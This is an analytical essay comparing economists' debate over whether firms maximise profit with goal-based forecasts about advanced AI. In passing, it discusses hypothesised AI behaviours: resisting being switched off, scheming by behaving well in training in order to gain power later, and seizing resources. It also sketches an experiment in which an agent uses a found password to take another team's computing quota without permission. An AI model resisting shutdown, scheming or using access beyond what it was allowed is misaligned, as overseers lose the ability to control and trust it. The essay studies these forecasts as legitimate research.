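# When powerful AI systems can be predicted from their goals

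## Firms that maximise profit and AI systems that pursue goals

A goal-based prediction is a forecast made by assuming that a system will do what best serves a stated goal, given what it knows and can do. People predict one another this way every day. A commuter who wants to reach the office by nine and has heard that the bridge is closed will probably take the tunnel. Economists predict firms in the same way. They assume that a firm wants profit, work out which price or level of output would yield the most, and forecast that the firm will choose something close to it. Many forecasts about advanced AI also use this method. A researcher supposes that a future system has some goal, asks what a capable agent would do to achieve it, and infers, for example, that the system would resist attempts to switch it off, since it could achieve little once it was off.

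A forecaster can predict a system's behaviour from its goal without knowing how a firm's managers reach decisions or what happens inside a neural network. Because the forecaster doesn't know these things, the prediction can fail without warning. A system can behave for years as if it pursued a goal and then, in new conditions, do something that the goal does not explain. Economists argued about this risk in predicting firms from the late 1930s to the mid-1950s, and much of their argument applies to AI.

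Both fields use utility functions, which give each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Most choices have uncertain results, so theorists usually work with expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a firm can sign a contract that pays 50 for certain, or one that pays 120 or nothing with equal chances. If its utility is the money it receives, the risky contract has an expected utility of 60 and the safe one 50, so the firm takes the risky one. If its utility is the square root of the money, the safe contract has an expected utility of about 7.1 and the risky one about 5.5, so the firm takes the safe one. A forecaster therefore can't predict the firm's choice just from knowing that it maximises expected utility, without also knowing its utility function.

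Reward is a score that developers use to train an AI system. The system acts, a person or a program scores what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system trained this way may not have a goal at all, and if it does, that goal may not be reward. A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further with reward. Developers turn it into a language-model agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model reads its task and the results so far and chooses an action, a program carries the action out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The agent's written instructions give it an explicit goal, but it also has whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

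### Businessmen who priced by rule of thumb

The economic theory under dispute was marginalism. It holds that a firm maximises profit by raising output as long as one more unit adds more to revenue than to cost, and stopping where the two additions, marginal revenue and marginal cost, are equal. Joan Robinson had extended the theory in 1933 to markets with imperfect competition, and economists wanted facts about how firms really set prices. Between 1936 and 1939, a group of Oxford tutors interviewed entrepreneurs about prices and investment. *Roy Harrod and the Oxford Economists' Research Group's Inquiry on Prices* (Besomi, 1998) reconstructs the inquiry.

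In 1939, R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published results on how firms set prices. A high proportion of the 38 firms that answered, which were not a representative sample, priced at what Hall and Hitch called full cost. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997) reports that a typical company estimated its unit cost in advance at some "normal" level of output and added one or more percentage margins, without considering marginal revenue. Hall and Hitch argued that producers could not know their demand curves, so a firm that followed this rule would reach maximum profit only by accident.

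They did not hold to this consistently. To explain why prices stayed rigid in the 1930s while output fell, they proposed that a firm with few rivals faces a kinked demand curve. If the firm raises its price, its rivals don't follow and it loses many customers, but if it cuts its price, they do follow and it gains few. Keeping its price unchanged therefore makes sense if the firm is maximising profit and has a fair idea of its demand. As Mongin points out, assuming such knowledge contradicts the claim that firms know nothing about demand.

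The American half of the dispute began with Richard Lester, a labour economist. He had noticed that after a minimum wage introduced around 1940 raised labour costs in the American South relative to the North, employment in some of the affected industries grew more in the South. Marginalists expected higher labour costs to reduce employment. In 1946 Lester published a survey asking employers how they responded when their relative costs went up. Their most frequent response was to make production more efficient, followed by labour-saving devices, greater sales efforts, and changes in the price or quality of products. Cutting output and employment, as the textbook competitive firm does, came last. The most frequent response was also a problem for the theory, because a firm that can become more efficient as soon as wages rise was presumably not maximising profit before. Lester concluded that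 his data cast doubt on marginalism as a whole.

Fritz Machlup replied to Lester and to the Oxford economists in the same year. He argued that questionnaires reach unrepresentative firms, and that businessmen and economists may not mean the same thing by the same words. He also defended marginalism, arguing that the surveys refuted only its simplest model, of short-run profit-seeking under perfect competition, and that other marginalist models could accommodate the findings. For example, firms in a cartel might use full-cost pricing to keep their prices in line, or the customary margin might reflect what a firm had learned about its customers.

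Economists remember the argument for its analogy with a driver overtaking a truck. To describe fully when the driver can safely overtake, a theorist would need the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them, the acceleration still available and several other quantities. No driver calculates any of this. In the version Machlup (1967) gave twenty years later in *Theories of the Firm*, the driver simply "sizes up" the situation and goes ahead. The equations can still describe what drivers do. Similarly, if a businessman doesn't compute marginal cost, that is no evidence that his firm's prices differ from the ones the computation would give. A firm whose prices do match is an as-if maximiser, meaning that it behaves like something maximising a quantity, whether or not it does the calculation.

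Machlup also used the analogy to show the theory's limits, a point readers tended to overlook. He asked how fast traffic will move, how fast Mr X will drive, how fog will affect the speed of traffic, and how fog will affect Mr X. The theory of overtaking can answer only the third question, and only with a direction, not a number. On the fourth, it offers a presumption that the facts may overturn. Price theory has the same limits. An economist can use it to predict which way the price of cotton textiles will move when wages rise, but not what the price will be, and it is unreliable about how any one corporation will respond. Machlup was defending direction-of-change predictions, which state which way behaviour moves when a cost, rule or opportunity changes, but not its level.

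This claim was narrower than the one the critics thought they were attacking, but it did not fully answer them. Mongin observes that much of Lester's evidence, and of Hall and Hitch's, was about directions of change, so limiting the theory to predicting those directions did not protect it from that evidence. Machlup's restriction to large numbers also makes his method hard to apply to AI. The oddities of individual drivers average out on a crowded road, but Machlup thought that with only a few cars about, one would need to study the drivers themselves. Forecasts about advanced AI often concern a single system or a handful of them. Running a million copies of one model does not solve this problem, since the copies share whatever peculiarities the model has.

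### Friedman on leaves, billiards and cigarettes

Milton Friedman turned these defences into a general doctrine in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He held that both sides had largely been arguing about the wrong question, which was whether businessmen really consult schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue. He thought the only relevant test of a hypothesis was to compare its predictions with experience, and that asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009) credits the essay with a major role in settling the dispute.

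Friedman began with an example from physics. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls very nearly as the formula for a vacuum predicts, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. The formula fails for a feather dropped through the same air, and a ball dropped from 30,000 feet also departs noticeably from it, even though the air is thinner there. The air pressure alone therefore doesn't show whether the formula will work. One has to find out where it works, and Friedman insisted that a statement of where it works is an essential part of the hypothesis.

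Friedman's best-known example is the leaves on a tree. Suppose that each leaf placed itself as if it sought the most sunlight it could get, knew the relevant laws of optics and could move at once to any free position. This correctly predicts that leaves grow denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, where something shades that side. Leaves do none of this, but the hypothesis works because sunlight helps them grow, so passive growth produces the same pattern as deliberate placement would. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations that govern the balls. Friedman was confident in this prediction because he thought that someone who could not somehow get the same results would not be an expert. He then took what he called a short step to the claim that firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand functions and chose accordingly.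 He supported this step partly by arguing that competition removes firms that do otherwise.

Friedman wrote of firms maximising expected returns, because profit in the ordinary sense is known only afterwards. He allowed that expected returns might mean either expected money receipts or expected utility, and he thought the first meaning suited firms better than it suited individuals.

The American cigarette industry is the most important example for judging forecasts. Friedman predicted that an economist could get broadly correct results about how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors selling an identical product. The same assumption fails to predict how they responded when the government put a ceiling on cigarette prices during the Second World War. Their costs presumably rose, so perfect competitors would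 have cut production, but the manufacturers largely respected the ceiling and produced substantially more. Friedman's explanation was that each firm wanted to hold its market share and protect its brand, and that a wartime tax on excess profits let firms pass much of the cost of doing so to the government. He saw no inconsistency in treating the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and as a monopolist for another, just as a chalk mark can be treated as a line on a graph and as a solid by the manufacturer who has to supply the chalk.

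A forecaster needs a valid abstraction, meaning a simplified description of a firm or AI system that predicts well enough for a stated question within a stated range of situations. Whether it predicts well enough depends on the available alternatives and on how much harm its errors would do. Describing a firm as a profit-maximiser, or an AI system as a goal-pursuer, can therefore be valid for some purposes and not for others.

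Friedman wrote that the failure of the competitive description under price control would "doubtless have been recognized before the event", but he gave no procedure for recognising it, which is a weakness in the doctrine. He conceded that the skill of applying a model comes from experience and cannot be taught as a set of rules. Economists had generations of experience with taxes and price controls, but no one has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than today's.

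A forecaster may have reason to consider mechanism, though Friedman's essay is often taken to recommend ignoring it. The usual reading makes Friedman an instrumentalist, who treats theories as tools for prediction and doesn't ask whether they are true. *Revisiting Friedman's “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2021) disputes that reading, partly because Friedman also wrote that science looks for a simpler structure beneath appearances. The example of the leaves shows why mechanism matters for forecasting. If leaves could move at once, as the hypothesis supposes, a tree shaded at noon should have rearranged its foliage by one o'clock. Anyone who knows that the pattern comes from slow growth can reject this forecast without testing it. Friedman himself preferred the growth explanation because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests.

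### Two firms with the same price

A small calculation shows how a rule of thumb and a maximiser can be indistinguishable, and what it takes to separate them. Suppose a firm is the only seller of some product and that at a price *P* it sells 100 − *P* units. Each unit costs *c* to make. Its profit is the margin on each unit times the number sold:

profit = (*P* − *c*)(100 − *P*)

Profit is largest when *P* = (100 + *c*)/2. With a unit cost of 20, a profit-maximising firm charges 60. A second firm in the same position ignores demand and always charges three times its unit cost, so it also charges 60. The two firms sell the same quantity and earn the same profit, and an observer could not tell them apart from any amount of data from this period.

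The unit cost could rise to 30, or it could stay at 20 while demand grows so that the firm sells 120 − *P* units.

| Situation | Maximiser: price | Units sold | Profit | Mark-up firm: price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 20, demand 100 − *P* | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Cost 30, demand 100 − *P* | 65 | 35 | 1,225 | 90 | 10 | 600 |
| Cost 20, demand 120 − *P* | 70 | 50 | 2,500 | 60 | 60 | 2,400 |

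When cost rises, the maximiser absorbs half of the increase and charges 65, while the mark-up firm charges 90 and loses most of its customers. An economist who had forecast only that prices would go up would have been right about both firms, and would have had no reason to doubt that the second one was maximising. The rise in demand is a better test for someone who can observe only the direction of price changes, because the maximiser raises its price and the mark-up firm does not. But in that case the mark-up firm gives up only 4 per cent of the attainable profit, so the shortfall would be hard to notice in its accounts.

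Suppose instead that, at every price, a 1 per cent increase cut sales by about 1.5 per cent. The most profitable price would then always be three times cost. A firm that charged three times cost without thinking about demand would act as if it were maximising profit however its costs changed, and would stop doing so only if customers became more or less sensitive to price. Whether a rule of thumb looks like maximisation therefore depends on both the rule and the conditions in which it is used.

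Robinson's theory implies that a firm's margin, as a share of its price, equals one divided by the price sensitivity of its customers, so margins should change when demand conditions change. At a conference in 1953, the economist Richard Heflebower reported that margins in industries with full-cost pricing did vary over the business cycle, roughly in step with demand. This counts against a rigid mark-up rule. Most American economists thought it settled the dispute in favour of profit maximisation, and by about 1955 most British ones probably agreed. Mongin's harsh criticism of this conclusion is partly fair, because Robinson's formula was precise enough to test and Heflebower did not attempt even a rough test. His evidence showed that firms take some account of demand, but not that they respond to it as a profit maximiser would.

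### Treating a machine as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and often illustrated them with a chess computer. Someone taking the physical stance works from the state of the computer's circuits and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance works from what the programmers built it to do, assuming nothing has broken. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a strong chess program can safely expect it to take an undefended queen without working through the physics of its circuits.

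Dennett went further than Friedman, who never suggested that leaves want sunlight. Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. A forecaster can use the stance without accepting that view. When the intentional stance predicts poorly, the forecaster can fall back on the design or physical stance. If the chess program has a known bug in its endgames, for example, an opponent who reasons from its design will do better there than one who expects the best move.

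Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, relies heavily on the intentional stance. Joe Carlsmith states this assumption in a report on scheming, the possibility that a model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Most discussion of alignment, he writes, assumes that we can predict certain advanced AIs well by treating them as though they pursue goals and reason about how to achieve them, much like the agents of economics and game theory. If such an agent wants X and knows that doing Y will bring about X, we should expect it to do Y.

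The assumption is about behaviour, and different kinds of internal mechanism could make it true. In what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness, a system's cognition divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it, made up of the system's knowledge of the world and its capacity to plan. The same engine could pursue a different goal just as well. In messy goal-directedness, the apparent pursuit of a goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and it is hard to distinguish final goals from means, skills and beliefs. The difference is one of degree, and Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. A person can plan an unfamiliar task from scratch, but can also reach for a cookie without having decided to.

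In the pricing example, the firm that computes its best price is clean, and the firm that triples its costs is an extreme case of mess. Carlsmith sees pressure on AI systems in both directions. Developers want systems that cope with new tasks and obstacles, which favours explicit reasoning about means over brittle heuristics. But a system that has to perform quickly within a limited range of situations may do better with good habits. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would misfire in cryptocurrency. Since every real system has limited resources and has met a limited range of situations, Carlsmith expects AIs at around human level, and even somewhat beyond it, to remain messy to some extent.

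If an AI system is messy, forecasters can be less certain that its apparent goals will survive a change of circumstances. They also have less reason to treat its capability as a fixed quantity that can serve any goal equally well. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred loves the work. Bob has every reason to do the job well, but he will probably do it worse than Fred because his compassion will interfere. If an AI's values and abilities are mixed together like this, a forecaster cannot assume that it would perform a task as well for an ulterior motive as it would for the task's own sake. A messy system could still be harmful, since humans are messy and some of them seek power very effectively.

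Some forecasts also require more goal-directedness than others. AlphaStar, an AI system trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to a fair range of situations in ways that tend to win games, and that may be enough to predict its play. Predicting that it was winning as part of a long-term plan for power would require assuming that it is far more goal-directed, which nobody does. Carlsmith thinks the same gap may exist for more capable systems, in which case even good evidence that they pursue assigned tasks in a goal-directed way would not be enough to predict scheming.

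Carlsmith assumes goal-directedness rather than arguing for it. He lists confusion about it, especially in neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands, among his top candidates for how thinking about alignment might have gone substantially wrong. He also describes the sceptical view that a model is a tangle that reliably earns high reward in the situations covered by its training. On this view, we can call the model goal-directed, but we shouldn't infer that its behaviour elsewhere will serve any one goal. The position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to give up reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones, because expecting a helpful assistant to keep trying to help in unfamiliar conditions also attributes a goal to it.

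## Stating a goal-based forecast that can turn out false

Attributing a goal to a system yields a forecast only if the goal rules out some behaviour. This condition is easy to miss, because a flexible enough goal fits anything the system could do.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah responds to an argument that very intelligent agents will be dangerous. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes choose a strategy when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better. People could not expect to catch a far more intelligent agent making such mistakes, because the agent could catch them too. On this argument, we should therefore model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and expected-utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts this way of modelling the agent but denies that we can learn anything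 about its goals from it.

His construction starts from the agent's policy, a complete rule for what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. If *h* is the history so far and *a* is the next action, the utility function is:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent with any other policy scores less. The agent therefore maximises *U*, whatever its policy is. If the agent can be switched off early, however, it could gain by departing from its policy once to stay on and then collecting more 1s. Giving it 0 at every step after a first departure removes that incentive.

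The theorem that usually justifies expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, does not exclude such functions. Most of its conditions concern gambles. When every action has a known result, the conditions require only a consistent ranking, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An observer who sees which history the agent chose can always construct a ranking with that history at the top.

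Suppose that a robot's motors take their commands from a random number generator, and that it twitches on the floor for a week and then breaks. Shah's construction supplies a utility function that the robot maximised by doing exactly this. If the robot had crossed the room and plugged itself into a charger, the construction would have supplied a different one. A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply and avoid breaking. Someone who attributed that goal to the random robot would expect it to protect itself, and would soon find out that they were wrong.

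The fewer sequences of actions a forecast allows, the more its success counts in favour of the goal. Suppose a robot takes ten steps, each to the left or to the right, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. All of them are consistent with the claim that the robot maximises some utility function over histories, but only one is consistent with the forecast that it will finish as far to the right as it can. The forecast that it will finish exactly four steps to the right of where it started allows 120 sequences, since the robot must take seven steps right and three left in some order.

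Shah argued against inferring goal-directedness from intelligence alone, and treated the argument that people are especially likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate matter. One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object maximises something in Shah's sense, but argues that a system worth modelling as a maximiser will at least look goal-directed to whoever models it. This standard is useful because a utility function that lists every twitch is as long as the record of twitches, so it doesn't make forecasting easier, whereas "win at chess" is a short description that covers millions of games.

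### Restricting the goal, the time and the beliefs

The simplest way to make the forecast falsifiable is to write the goal down before observing the behaviour. Often nobody knows the goal, so the forecaster has to name a limited set of admissible goals and predict something that would hold under all of them. *A simple toy coherence theorem* limits the set by attaching value only to the state of the world at a final time, so that an agent gets no credit for the steps it takes. This rules out Shah's function. The forecaster also has to rule out indifference, because an agent that valued all final states equally could still do anything.

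A forecast's time horizon matters because opposite actions can serve the same goal over different periods. A firm that sells below cost lowers its profit this quarter but may raise it over five years by driving out a rival. If the forecaster can choose the period afterwards, either a price cut or a price rise will seem to maximise profit.

An observer can also explain almost any action by pairing a fixed goal with a convenient belief. If a robot turns away from its charger, for example, it may have been mistaken about where the charger was. The forecast therefore has to specify what the system knows and what it can do. More memory would help a chess engine win, but ordinary engines don't shut down other programs to get it, because their designers let them choose only among legal moves. Their goal predicts which of those moves they will choose.

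### Predicting the win without the moves

An amateur who plays a modern chess engine can be nearly certain that the engine will win, but can't predict most of its moves. An amateur who could predict them all could play as well as the engine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized this kind of example in AI safety.

The outcome is predictable because many different sequences of moves lead to it and the engine is much better than its opponent at finding one. Without that gap in ability, knowing the goal is little help. When two equally strong engines play each other, for example, both are trying to win, so we can't predict the winner from their goals. A single action is predictable when it is so much better than the alternatives that any competent player would choose it, such as capturing an undefended queen.

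A forecaster should therefore say whether a prediction concerns an outcome or an action. "The system will gain control of the computers it runs on" is about an outcome, and "the system will copy itself to another machine" is about an action. If the system never copies itself, the second forecast has failed, but the first may still come true by another route. A forecaster can legitimately defend the first forecast this way, but without a deadline could do so forever. If the system does copy itself, that confirms the forecast about the action but doesn't show that the system could have kept control once people noticed.

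### What the assumption of maximising claims

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that Friedman had confused several kinds of claim in his essay by calling them all "assumptions". Someone who assumes that a system maximises may be making any of these claims, and each needs different support.

A negligibility assumption is the claim that some factor is present but too weak to matter for the question, like the air resistance on Friedman's compact ball. For an AI system, this means assuming that it has habits and quirks but that they won't affect the forecast. Whether this is true depends on what one is forecasting. When demand rose in the earlier pricing example, the mark-up firm's failure to maximise was negligible for forecasting its profit but not its price.

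A domain assumption restricts a theory to cases where some condition holds. One forecast with such an assumption is "If an AI system plans consistently towards one long-term goal, it will resist being switched off." It could be true even if no developer ever builds such a system. To apply it to a particular system, a forecaster needs separate evidence that the system meets the condition. Carlsmith assumes goal-directedness, so a forecaster still has to find that evidence. Friedman suggested that important theories tend to have unrealistic assumptions. Musgrave answered that this is a defect in domain assumptions, because the less realistic the condition, the fewer cases the theory covers.

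A heuristic assumption is a simplification that the theorist intends to correct. Newton first worked out how a planet would move if only the sun attracted it, then added the pull of the other planets. A forecaster might similarly begin with an agent that has one goal and perfect information, then add conflicting habits and mistaken beliefs. If the forecaster stops after the first step, a failed prediction shows only that the calculation was unfinished.

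Musgrave saw that a theorist under criticism can retreat from one kind of claim to another. A forecaster who says that an AI system's quirks don't matter may respond to a failed prediction by saying that the theory was meant only for more coherent systems, and later by calling it a first approximation. Each of these positions is respectable if the forecaster states it before the result comes in.

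### Ngo asks Yudkowsky for predictions

In late 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this by text chat. Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that a highly consequentialist AI, one that steers events towards particular outcomes, would be very dangerous. He was less sure how much we can learn from this abstraction about the systems people will build first. For example, he thought Yudkowsky's earlier work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, had relied too heavily on a powerful idea and paid too little attention to how such ideas become messier in the real world.

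Yudkowsky replied that he had made a different mistake. He said his argument was correct but about the wrong subject, because deep learning had produced capable systems without recursive self-improvement, simply by applying more computing power. He compared this with a start-up that worries about serving a million users and fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app, though its theory of how to serve those users might still be right. He said that pointing to messiness doesn't help a forecaster much unless it also indicates which way things will shift. Ngo answered that they will shift away from the abstraction. Yudkowsky held that "good abstractions still apply, just with some messiness around them".

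Ngo then argued, I think rightly, that a forecast about the world needs the extra premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that premise is left unstated, an argument that is correct about the abstraction can be wrong about the future. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. In Musgrave's terms, the premise was an unstated domain assumption.

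Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence, because humans had reached the moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna. Ngo repeated that he wanted successful predictions that someone had made using the theory. Yudkowsky said that these were rare because people had already reached the theory's deep predictions by common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and a sceptic will object that everybody already knew that. But evolutionary psychology also explains why people didn't evolve to enjoy rolling down hills instead.

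Yudkowsky did offer some predictions. One was that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for a way round it. Another was that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to weight outcomes and the possible paths to them, and to divide limited resources between conflicting plans using the products of those weights. The first is a direction-of-change prediction of the kind Machlup defended, and it can turn out false, since a firm that always triples its costs won't look for a loophole. But many theories in which people want money make the same prediction, so its success is little evidence for expected utility in particular. The second is closer to what Ngo wanted, although in 2021 nobody had built the systems it described.

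Ngo found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for unobservable things should add so little to our understanding of observable ones. He said that people had often fallen for elegant theories that fitted old data, and that advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky responded that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation, and that refusing to reason from them would mean relying on some other, unstated theory. He said that someone lost in a forest without a map still tries to work out which way is north, but should walk that way with less confidence than a person with a map. Ngo thought that having only two examples made the lack of successful predictions about them more worrying.

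Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the discussion in public comments, some of which are reproduced in the log of a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was judging expected utility as if it were a theory like Newton's gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune. He saw it as more like probability theory or arithmetic, which people test against a particular situation to see if it applies, rather than asking for a daring prediction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was definite enough for anything to fit it or fail to fit it. He compared expected utility with George Soros's theory of reflexivity, whose supporters can also list things it predicts. He asked for advance predictions to distinguish precise ideas from "evocative metaphors", much as one might ask a confident speaker to bet.

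Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory, provided that different facts would have counted against it. But Shah's construction shows that no facts could count against expected utility alone. The old facts instead support the additional claims about what people want and believe, and an outsider can't easily tell whether Yudkowsky chose those claims before or after looking at the facts. That makes Ngo's request reasonable, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's forecasts are wrong.

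### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took up Ngo's request in the comments by proposing a prediction about bacterial metabolism. He said he had seen no data on whether it held.

A bacterium carries energy in a molecule called ATP, which becomes ADP when the cell spends that energy. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B and also turn B back into A, which is useful because their surroundings sometimes supply more of one and sometimes more of the other. Running both reactions at once can burn ATP for no gain, a process that biologists call a futile cycle. Wentworth's general prediction was that at any given time one can assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that turning A into B uses one ATP, that turning B into A recovers none, and that the cell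 does both. The values *v* must then satisfy:

*v*(A) + *v*(ATP) ≤ *v*(B) + *v*(ADP)

*v*(B) ≤ *v*(A)

Adding the two lines gives *v*(ATP) ≤ *v*(ADP). If charged ATP is worth more than spent ADP, no assignment of values fits, and the prediction fails for that cell. Without this condition on ATP, a tester could give every substance a value of zero and all reactions would pass, making the prediction as empty as the claim that the twitching robot maximises something.

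Wentworth also sketched a version for uncertain futures. The value of a stored resource, such as fat, should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might encounter, with consistent weights across resources. He expected exceptions to these predictions to reveal that the cell was doing something useful that the model had left out. If biologists investigated an exception and found no such benefit, he would count it as a big strike against expected utility theory.

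Nobody appears to have run this test as he described it, but biologists have done related work. In *Enzyme economy in metabolic networks*, Liebermeister (2014) had already derived a similar condition by assuming that cells balance the benefit of each enzyme against the burden it places on the cell. In such a cell, reactions run from lower to higher "economic potentials" and there are no futile cycles. This result is about ideal cells, so it isn't evidence that real cells behave this way.

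Reznik, Mehta and Segrè (2013), in *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth*, came closer to a test with data. They used a model that assumes maximum growth to calculate a shadow price for each substance, which measures how much the cell's growth would change if that substance built up or ran down. In yeast, the shadow prices tracked how strongly measured substances limited growth. They also examined *E. coli* after changes in its carbon and nitrogen supply. According to *Variability of Metabolite Levels Is Linked to Differential Metabolic Pathways*, substances that the model marked as limiting growth fluctuated less than those with a shadow price of zero. These findings support the idea that substances have something like values to a cell, but they don't show that cells suppress the reactions that lose value.

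Direct evidence on futile cycles is mixed. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* describes one cycle in *E. coli* that the cell regulates tightly and keeps to a minimum. Another cycle consumed 8.2 per cent of the ATP produced in a culture growing very slowly, at a dilution rate of 0.01 per hour. Jakowec and Finkel (2025), in *Controlled burn*, report that apparently wasteful pathways occur in a wide range of bacteria and argue that many of them carry signals that help cells adapt to stress. Such signalling would be the kind of overlooked benefit Wentworth predicted, though he had also expected signalling to matter little in metabolic networks. Jakowec and Finkel also suggest that bacteria in supposedly starved laboratory cultures may have energy to spare.

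A defender could use these two explanations to excuse almost any futile cycle. In a fair test, biologists would name the signal first, then block the cycle and check whether the cells do worse.

### "The AI will seek resources"

In the discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky complained that optimists describe future AI too abstractly. He said they picture an AI that designs molecular factories when asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Pessimistic forecasts can shift in the same way. People usually derive the common forecast "The AI will seek resources" from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. The forecast could mean that a program will request more memory or that it will seize a power station. The first reading is trivially true because every working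 system uses some resources, and the second can't turn out false because the forecast gives no date by which the seizure must happen.

A testable version might read as follows:

> Researchers will take the most capable model that Anthropic sells to the general public on 1 March 2027 and connect it to a simulated company network. They will tell it to finish as many of 100 data-processing jobs as it can in a simulated week, using only its own team's computing quota. In 200 runs the quota will be enough for all 100 jobs, and in another 200 it will be enough for only 60. In every run the agent can work within its quota, ask a supervisor for more, or use a password it finds to take computing time from another team. The share of runs in which it takes the other team's time will be at least 20 percentage points higher when its quota is short. The researchers will publish the results by 30 September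 2027, and a difference of less than 10 points will count against this forecast.

The forecast assumes that the agent's goal is to finish jobs, and predicts that it will treat the quota rule as an obstacle. An agent trying to follow its instructions would ask the supervisor or leave some jobs undone. The comparison between quotas matters because an agent that took computing time equally often under both quotas might just habitually use any password it finds. If the true difference were 20 points, chance would produce a measured difference below 10 points in at most about one in fifty such experiments. A result between 10 and 20 points would be inconclusive.

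The researchers would also have to check the agent's abilities and beliefs. They could give it permission to use the password in separate runs, and if the agent still couldn't use it, the experiment would be void. The agent might also suspect that the network is simulated. The forecaster has to say beforehand whether to count runs where it does, or a failed forecast will be easy to blame on the agent's suspicions.

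A negative result would not refute the claim that much more capable systems will take resources without permission. Anyone who still held that claim would need to say how capable a system must be before the 20-point difference appears, then repeat the experiment when a developer releases a system that capable.

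## Finding what would make a system behave like a maximiser

The forecast about the computing quota assumes that an agent will keep pursuing its goal when a rule stands in the way. A forecaster needs some reason to expect this before running the experiment, and may have nothing else to rely on for systems that nobody has built yet. Several processes could make a system behave like a maximiser. Competition or training may eliminate systems that fall short of maximising. A system may learn from its own results, or calculate the best action. Other agents may exploit its inconsistencies until it gets rid of them. All of these processes depend on conditions that often fail, and even when the conditions hold, the result may not be a maximiser.

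### Survivors of competition

Friedman was making a selection argument when he said that competition removes firms that don't maximise. Such an argument holds that the survivors of competition or training behave like maximisers because the process removed or altered the rest. Armen Alchian had published a more careful version three years earlier, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He denied that "maximise profit" even tells a manager what to do. Under uncertainty each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap, so a manager can't pick out the action that will earn the most. But competition still removes firms that make losses and leaves those that make profits, whatever the reasons for their managers' choices.

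Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though none of them planned ahead. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he won't change his workforce. Firms that already use less labour will have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the industry will come to use less labour per unit of capital. A survey like Lester's could not detect this shift. But the prediction is about the population of firms, and no individual firm need change.

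Alchian made a weaker claim about surviving firms than Friedman did. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't have to do as well as possible, just as someone wins a race even if everyone runs slowly. A surviving firm may also have been lucky. In an example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won equally often again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

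*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts how later economists tried to close the gap between surviving and maximising. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that if firms compete hard enough, only those close to the best possible policy will earn enough to stay in business. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone who believes in profit maximisation because of selection should model the selection itself. Such a model is useful for forecasting because, unlike an assumption of maximisation, it can show when the survivors will not be maximisers.

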